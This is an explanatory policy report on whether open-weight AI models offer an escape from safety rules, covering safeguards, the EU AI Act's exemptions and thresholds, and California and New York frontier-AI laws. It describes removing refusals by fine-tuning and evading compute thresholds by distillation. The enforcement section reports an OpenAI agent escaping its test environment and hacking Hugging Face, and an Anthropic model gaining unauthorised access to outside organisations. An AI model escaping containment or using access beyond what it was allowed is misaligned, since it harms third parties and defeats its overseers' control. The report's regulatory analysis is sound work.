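# Open-weight AI models as an escape route from safety rules for closed AI developers

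## What are open-weight models, and how could they provide an escape from safety rules?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and other people use the model through an app or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed; DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight. Governments have begun to impose safety mandates, which are legal duties on a developer to assess, reduce or report a model's dangers. Some of the protections that lawmakers have in mind work only while the developer keeps the parameters private. The concern is that if the rules burden closed models more than open ones, users and developers could move to open models, and closed developers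 could cut their own safeguards to compete.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training them takes enormous computing power, but they are stored in files that cost almost nothing to copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that anyone who obtains the weights has the model without needing the resources to build one.

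Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't control fine-tuning after releasing the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model forbids it, handles it or supervises it.

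Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Some models are available both through a host and as a download. Amazon published a model called Ergo in December 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers could either use it on Amazon's cloud or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

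People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, and that licences often restrict use. The EU's AI Act defines its own, narrower class of free and open-source models, with conditions on licence, published information and payment. For safety, the availability of the weights matters more than the licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

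### One request, three routes

A request for working code that exploits a known flaw in a hospital's server software could come from a criminal or from the hospital's own security team, and the wording might be identical.

At a closed service, the request goes through several checks. A filter may block it before it reaches the model, the model may refuse it because its developer trained it to, and a second filter may block the answer. The service also ties the request to an account, so its staff can notice that the same customer asked about hospital networks the day before, and can shut the account. If somebody finds a way around these protections, the developer can repair the filter or the model for every user at once. The trained refusal is a weight-level safeguard, which is built into the model. The filters, monitoring and bans are service-level safeguards, which are part of the service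 around it. Both kinds can fail, but AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that argues for open release, acknowledges that restricted access and filters measurably lower several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Now the same person sends the same words to a company hosting an open-weight model. The trained refusal still works if the host runs the model as its developer published it. Any other safeguards are up to the host, which can see the account and the text. It could filter both questions and answers, or do very little. The original developer sees none of this. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, and there are many. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed seven API platforms that offered the model on its first day. Stout's *Open Models,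 Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost. That reasoning applies to hosts as much as to closed developers, but only if hosts check how customers use the models.

When a user runs a downloaded copy of a model, nobody else sees the requests. The only protection left is whatever safety training the developer built into the weights, and the user can train it out, sometimes "with trivial ease", as AI Frontiers concedes. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. A developer who later discovers a danger cannot recall the downloaded copies.

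Casual attackers are still limited by the hardware and skill they need, though less than they used to be. Meta says its 816-billion-parameter model, Muse Spark Open, runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave this version extra safety training because it expected people to run it outside a hosted service. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model's documentation, which still recommends adding further guardrails.

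### Who publishes weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Lambert reckoned in October 2026 that, but for two new American models, more than 20 Chinese ones would have ranked above the best Western one. The main developers are these:

- Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, publishes models in its Qwen family. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models.
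- DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model alarmed American legislators in 2025, still publishes weights, recently those of V4.1-Flash.
- Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has since added Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, is another Chinese lab and released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.
- Mistral, a French company, offered its Large 4 model through an API in early October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The licence is free until a company sells hosting of the model, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.
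- Nvidia, the American chip maker, publishes weights for its Nemotron models.
- Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence of its own, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes as generous but not open source.
- Meta publishes some models and keeps its strongest ones closed.

Meta has not always held that position. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source necessary for a good AI future, and Meta's Llama models were the best-known open weights in the West. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, also reports his commercial argument that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully what to release.

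Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that it was even less accessible than rivals' paid models because outsiders could use its API only through a private preview, though Meta hoped to open later versions. On 10 August, Zuckerberg turned back towards openness with a long essay against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence the same day. Meta also promised to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

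The return was partial. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when the model appeared in early September. In mid-October Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products. A few days later it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is version 1.2 with added safety training. The licence for Muse Spark Open has an acceptable-use policy and requires companies that make more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

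So Meta now releases open models that are somewhat less capable than its best. AI Frontiers had already described the same pattern at OpenAI, which published the open model GPT-OSS in August 2025, two days before releasing the stronger, closed GPT-5.

### What a rival outside the rules changes

A developer that adopts safeguards alone gives its rivals an advantage. Filters use computing power on every request, testing delays a launch, and a cautious model turns away some legitimate customers. Developers might all accept the same precautions if they could be sure the others would too, and a mandate on every closed developer can provide that assurance.

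As a hypothetical example, two closed developers each charge $10 for a piece of work, and a full set of safeguards adds $1. If only one adopts them, it charges $11 while its rival charges $10. If the law requires both to adopt them, both charge $11. The safeguards still cost money, but neither company loses customers to the other by having them.

If an open-weight model outside the law does the same work for $8, it undercuts the closed developers by $2 before the mandate and by $3 afterwards. The added dollar is a residual penalty, a disadvantage that closed developers still bear against open-weight rivals after a mandate has bound all closed developers equally. The other $2 existed before the mandate, so it should not be counted as a cost of regulation.

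Zuckerberg has made a version of this argument about delays. He warned in the August essay that any policy slowing American releases, "even by a month", could let foreign models race ahead (quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He was writing about foreign rivals, not open ones, though the leading Chinese rivals do publish weights. His company would also gain from lighter rules. The essay gives no estimate of how many customers a month's delay would drive away.

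### The escape argument in five premises

The full argument needs each of these to be true:

1. Safety mandates bind open-weight models less than closed ones.
2. Open-weight models carry weaker safeguards.
3. Open-weight models are close substitutes for closed ones.
4. Users switch to them because of the safeguards on closed models.
5. Closed developers respond by cutting their own safeguards.

The first premise can hold in two ways. A law may explicitly exempt open weights, or it may impose a duty on everyone that only closed developers can carry out, such as monitoring for misuse after release. A law that imposed the same duties on both and could be enforced against both would count against the premise, as would one that burdened open developers more. AI Frontiers argues that open developers usually do bear the heavier burden, because a company with custody of its model can comply with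 licensing, export controls and liability rules far more easily than one that has given its model away. Exemptions also tend to exclude the most capable models. Constantin notes that the EU's open-source exemption does not cover models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and those are the models that a frontier developer would most want to free from the rules.

The second premise would be wrong if a downloadable model's protections survived determined fine-tuning, or if such a model had never learned the dangerous material. Evidence that hosts filter as strictly as closed services would weaken the premise for hosted models but not for downloaded ones. The comparison also has to be between particular products. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices vary widely among developers, so an open model from a careful developer could be safer than a closed model from a careless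 one.

How closely open models can substitute for closed ones depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo beside those of its rivals. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a set of Amazon's own engineering tasks, kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo was the best open model with 65.4, while Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. On a test of scientific work, the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored nearly twice as much as the best open one. Amazon was promoting its own product and ran many of these tests itself, but that doesn't easily explain why the results vary so much by task, since several of them are favorable to its competitors.

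A business choosing a supplier will care about gaps of that size, but an attacker may not, because a model only has to be good enough for the attack. The capability lag matters more here. This is the time the best open-weight models take to match what the best closed ones could do. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag for cyber skills was four to seven months. A lag that stayed at several years would be strong evidence against the third premise. If the lag is a few months, keeping a capability behind a closed service delays its arrival in open-weight models by only that long.

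The fourth premise is about motive, which market shares cannot establish. Hedlin gives other reasons for choosing open weights, including that they are often cheaper and that companies can adapt them and keep confidential data on their own machines. Amazon says its customers asked for control. A firm's move to open weights supports the premise only if the firm would have stayed with the closed service had the safeguards been looser and everything else the same. A firm that leaves to save money would have left anyway. Some cases are mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral was pitching to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, but a business could lose access through a safety restriction, a trade dispute or a supplier's change of plan. The case of the hospital's security team, which was refused help with testing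 its own servers, would clearly support the premise.

On the fifth premise, closed developers can respond to open-weight competition without cutting safeguards. They can lower prices, build better models, publish an open model of their own or lobby for limits on everyone else's. They may also not need to respond much. Stout argues that free substitutes pose little threat while customers keep paying for the most capable models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, fears that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, which Stout also disputes. Neither is describing a cut in safeguards. A closed developer also cannot lawfully drop a safeguard that the law requires, so it can cut only what it does beyond the legal minimum, unless it complies in name only or persuades legislators to lower the minimum. Evidence for the premise would be a closed developer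 removing a particular protection because of open-weight competition.

### Three forms of escape

People who speak of an escape route can mean different events, and the premises do not all matter equally to each.

In user-side escape, users leave a regulated model for one with fewer safeguards. This requires the second, third and fourth premises but not the fifth, since closed developers could keep their safeguards while a few determined users went elsewhere. One criminal group that switches after a refusal might do far more harm than ten thousand companies that switch to a cheaper model for customer service, so download and revenue figures will be a poor measure of the danger.

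Developer-side escape happens when a developer chooses a form or place of release that a mandate does not cover. It could happen even if no users cared about safeguards. It depends almost entirely on the first premise and on whether having fewer legal duties is worth what the developer gives up. A company that makes its living by selling access to its model would give up a lot by publishing the weights, whereas Meta gave up little in the Llama years.

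Meta's record is therefore a fair place to look for this kind of escape, but there is little sign of it. The company closed its models in April 2026 and partly reopened them in August, publicly citing safety at first and the distribution of power later. Those may not be its real reasons, since a company has little cause to announce that it is avoiding a regulation. But Meta has kept its most capable models closed, even though heavier rules would make escape most valuable for them. A developer trying to escape those rules would more likely have opened Muse Wonder than kept it closed.

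In the last form, closed developers as a group lower their safeguards. A company that fears losing business may do this before any customers leave. It can also happen without open-weight models, since closed developers compete with one another and can cut any protection that the law does not require. A loosened safeguard at a closed company is therefore poor evidence for the escape argument until someone shows that the company was responding to competition from open-weight models.

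## What does the EU AI Act require of open-weight models?

The EU's AI Act treats AI models separately from the products built on them. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many kinds of task. An AI system is the thing people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act has open-source exemptions for both, but the model exemptions are narrow. They exempt developers from some documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU. The Act requires safety tests only for systemic-risk models, its legal class for the most capable general-purpose models, and the model exemptions do not cover that class.

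The Act's duties fall on the provider, who is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public library for download in the EU puts a model on the market, just as opening an API does.

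### The exemptions, article by article

The amended text of Article 2(12), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts open-source AI systems from the Act, with some large exceptions. A high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, stays covered. So does any system under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which makes providers tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark generated content. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for open-source projects, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". An ordinary chatbot falls under Article 50, so the exemption does not help its maker. It also does not help a company that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model, because Article 2(12) covers only systems.

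The rules for models begin in Article 53. In the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties:

- It must keep technical documentation, including the results of its tests, for the authorities to request.
- It must give information to companies that build on the model.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
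- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from the two documentation duties. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use is already fairly transparent. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Developers must also still cooperate with the Commission.

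Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the law, it must stop representing the provider and tell the AI Office why, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 54(6) exempts providers of free and open-source models from these requirements.

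Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists one more exemption, in Article 25(4). The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts, but suppliers who give their tools away under open-source licences are exempt. The article expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption.

The exemptions in Articles 53 and 54 no longer apply once a model is classed as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then meet every requirement in those articles and four more under Article 55, which the European Commission summarises for developers. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 has no open-source exception. Whether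 a developer can technically meet these duties after releasing the weights is a separate question.

### Which licences qualify

Providers must do more than publish a model's weights to qualify for the exemptions. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the conditions. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

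The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer may ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out groups of users. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate licence for companies above a certain size or for specific commercial uses.

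The developer also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts it as charging if people must buy support to get the model, can reach it only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded platform, or must hand over personal data for commercial purposes. A developer can still give the model away and sell optional extras alongside it, such as support or a premium version.

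Several prominent open-weight models probably fail these tests. Meta's terms for large companies using Muse Spark Open, and Mistral's for companies that sell hosting of Large 4, look like the commercial restrictions that the guidelines rule out. If so, both developers would have to produce the same paperwork as a closed developer, whatever the size of the model. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice. The exemption therefore favours developers who give up the most control, many of whom are currently Chinese.

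### The compute marks, and who becomes a provider

A model's classification usually depends on two thresholds for training compute. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the higher threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

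A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of its open-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

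People who download a model and change it can become providers, but rarely do. The Commission counts them as providers only if the change significantly alters what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. Its practical test is whether the change used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on the Article 55 duties too. Otherwise, it only has to document its changes and the data it used for them.

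### Four models compared

Suppose four developers based outside the EU each release a general-purpose model in the EU. Two train their models with 5 × 10^24 operations and two with 5 × 10^25. In each pair, one developer publishes the weights on terms that meet all the EU conditions, and the other sells access through an API.

| Duty | Open, 5 × 10^24 | Closed, 5 × 10^24 | Open, 5 × 10^25 | Closed, 5 × 10^25 |
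|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission of systemic-risk status | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
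| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Publishing the weights of a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations exempts its developer from three administrative duties, but there is no exemption for models above that threshold. Below it, the Act doesn't require safety tests for either open or closed models. A developer that wants to avoid the EU's safety duties therefore gains a great deal by staying under the threshold, but nothing in law by publishing its weights.

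The missing documentation has some bearing on safety because it would show the AI Office how a developer tested a model, which the office might use to decide whether a smaller model belongs in the higher class. The office can still ask an exempt developer for information, but it has to know what to ask for, and it may have nobody in the EU to send the request to.

### Under the line, or out of the class

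Compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in Washington even though the model it was based on was well under the compute threshold. The Commission can classify such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Until it does, the provider has no Article 55 duties.

The rules for counting compute also make it easier to stay below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer must count the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private training examples, but not the compute used to train the large one. A developer could therefore spend 10^26 operations on an unreleased model and publish a distilled copy with a reportable total of 5 × 10^24. The guidelines also accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer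 could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model that had in fact exceeded the threshold.

A provider above the threshold can also get out of the class by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission says that this standard will rise as the most advanced models improve. That could help open-weight developers, whose models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. Because the test compares a model with its rivals and not with what an attacker could use it for, an open model might have the hacking ability that placed a closed model in the class half a year earlier, while its developer argues that it no longer counts as advanced. The provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. It can't cite its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than a reason to ignore it.

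### Leaving the EU out

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they put a model on the EU market. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid the Act by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

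This would deter most European businesses, because they would have to publish a summary of training data they had never seen. It would not stop an individual in the EU from downloading the files in breach of the licence. A closed developer can refuse European customers, but a developer that has published its weights can do little except state the terms.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, excludes the EU from the licence for its Hunyuan models. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that others had built with the model. Under the guidelines that followed in July, Meta would probably still have counted as the provider because of that exception. These licences are the clearest sign of developers trying to escape EU rules, but they don't show whether the developers wanted to avoid the AI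 Act, data protection law or copyright law.

A developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore the Act. The Commission can fine such a company but may struggle to collect. It would have more influence over a developer that also sells API access to European customers, as several Chinese labs do, because that developer could lose those sales.

### Copies, changes and hosts

The Commission's strongest power is to make a provider recall a model. A closed developer can comply by switching the model off, but an open-weight developer can only take down its own download page.

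People can also easily modify the copies already in circulation without becoming providers. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, reaching the threshold of one third of its compute would mean training it on another 5 trillion. Someone who removes its refusals by fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission could argue that such a change significantly raises the systemic risk and so meets the principle underlying the threshold. But in its advice to developers, the Commission uses the one-third figure as the test and reassures them that most fine-tuning falls below it.

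A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model and sells access under the model's original name has not developed the model, so it does not fit the Act's definition of a provider. The Act's rules on general-purpose models therefore do not require the host to filter or monitor anything, even when the model is in the systemic-risk class.

Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and the original R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't expect them to retrain those models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

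### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the exemptions for open models and the systemic-risk duties remain the same. It postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the high-risk exception in Article 2(12) will matter little until then.

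The amendment also added to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably produces such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Open-source systems are subject to the ban because Article 5 is one of the exceptions to the open-source exemption in Article 2(12).

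The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list suitable measures. Some can be built into the weights, such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. Others, such as filters and abuse detection, need a running service. When people get round a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. A provider that still controls its system may also have to follow up misuse. So the ban exempts nobody, but in practice it will require more of a closed developer. It also applies only to systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until somebody builds a product around it.

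### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act describes the Article 55 duties only in general terms. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for providers of systemic-risk models.

Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included none of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. So most of the strongest open-weight models at that time came from companies that had not signed, though a developer can join later.

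A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce their fines in recognition of their commitments. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of an escape from the rules, because Meta kept the same legal duties and accepted the risk of closer questioning in return for more freedom over how to fulfil them.

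The Digital Omnibus made that freedom more secure by removing from Article 56(6) the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Such approval could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI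 models* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. More than 30 companies got letters, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not joined voluntary talks or published their training summaries. Open-weight developers must publish those summaries even when they are exempt from other paperwork, so they could have received this second set too. It is not known how many did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were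 among the recipients, but the Commission has not published the full list, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The specific cases officials have publicly discussed involve closed developers. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission's digital chief Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, adds that the office had found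 the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The Act may not cover those incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or testing before they reach the market, and Huxiu's article argues that this exempts an unreleased model from the duties to test and report. The Commission's guidelines partly contradict this, saying that a model's life begins with its main training run and that a provider's duties can cover all of it. But they do not settle whether those duties apply to a model that a company never releases. Closed developers may have an advantage here, since they can keep using a powerful model internally, whereas publishing weights for download in the EU always puts a model on the market.

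By early December, the Commission had reportedly sent requests for information but had not imposed fines or recalls. The incidents that prompted its toughest statements happened at closed companies, so this record isn't evidence that it is more lenient toward open-weight developers. It has not yet dealt publicly with a developer that releases a systemic-risk model for download, appoints no representative and does not answer its letters.

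## How do US state AI laws treat open weights?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. The Californian and New York laws have no exemption for open weights, and both count publishing a model's weights as deploying it. But they mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk and let them choose their own safeguards, so an open-weight developer can comply almost as easily as a closed one. They also apply only to models trained with more than ten times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, which probably excludes many open-weight models.

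Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, then rewrote it in 2026 to match California's law more closely. The Illinois law was signed in July 2026, and both it and the RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (late October 2026) covers these three states.

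### Who and what the laws cover

The main definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are practically identical:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, using or intending to use that much compute.
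- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under the same control.
- To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

People who download weights can do everything on that last list, so publishing weights is clearly deployment. The only exception is for sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. A developer could use it to send the weights to an outside tester, but would have difficulty using it to justify a public download page.

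SB 53 mentions the open-source community once, among the groups that California's Department of Technology should hear from when it reviews the law's definitions. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, says that the transparency and incident rules apply whether or not a developer open-sources its models, and nothing in the final text changes that. New York's act exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A New York university, unlike a company, could therefore publish the weights of a research model without any duties under the act.

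Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is unlikely to become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that person has used. A small amount of added training should not be enough to qualify, even if somebody else used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the original model.

The compute threshold probably excludes more open-weight models than any exemption would. Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in training, well above the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about 450 trillion tokens of training text, 30 times what it had, to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Newer models use more compute, and some may exceed that threshold, but developers seldom publish the totals.

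The laws don't cover closed models below the threshold either, but open-weight developers benefit more if they can match last year's best closed models with less compute. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them.

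### Duties before and after release

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives the state ways to check their claims. Most of the law's duties cover work a developer does before release or internally.

| Duty | Who owes it | Can an open-weight developer meet it as easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Mostly, but responding to incidents is harder |
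| Publish a transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large developers | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Yes |
| Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Large developers | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Only if it hears of them |
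| Protect whistleblowers (California) | All frontier developers | Yes |

The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. Neither statute requires input filters, account bans or any other specific safeguard, so an open-weight developer can write a framework that relies on testing and safety training before release.

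The legal risk depends on what a developer has promised, because either state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A closed developer that promises to monitor accounts can be fined for failing to do so. An open-weight developer would avoid that fine because it would never have made the promise. The closed developer could also drop the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state laws therefore do little to stop closed developers from weakening safeguards under competitive pressure.

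The drafting also avoids some obvious conflicts with open release. The framework must cover security for "unreleased model weights", so developers don't have to explain how they will keep published weights secret. The basic transparency report covers simple facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers can use a model card, the document they usually publish with a model, as the report. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards don't give enough information to govern open-weight models once others build on them.

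As in the EU, a closed developer may avoid some duties by using a model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that external deployment triggers the public reports, while the state receives information about internal use confidentially.

Incident reporting depends much more on the developer's control of the model after release. California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives the developer 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A closed developer may see an attack in its logs, while an open-weight developer may learn about one from the news or never learn about it. Neither statute requires the open-weight developer to look for incidents.

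Some of the incident definitions also fit downloaded models badly. One covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but a copy on somebody else's computer has no such controls. Another covers unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises modification. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as an incident no matter who is running the model, and the developer must report it on learning of it, even though it can no longer recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this inability to recall copies as one of the defining difficulties of open weights.

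Under the statutes, an open-weight developer could not leave a danger out of its assessment just because another downloadable model already supplies the same dangerous information. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or the model's release, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers may disregard risks from information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model.

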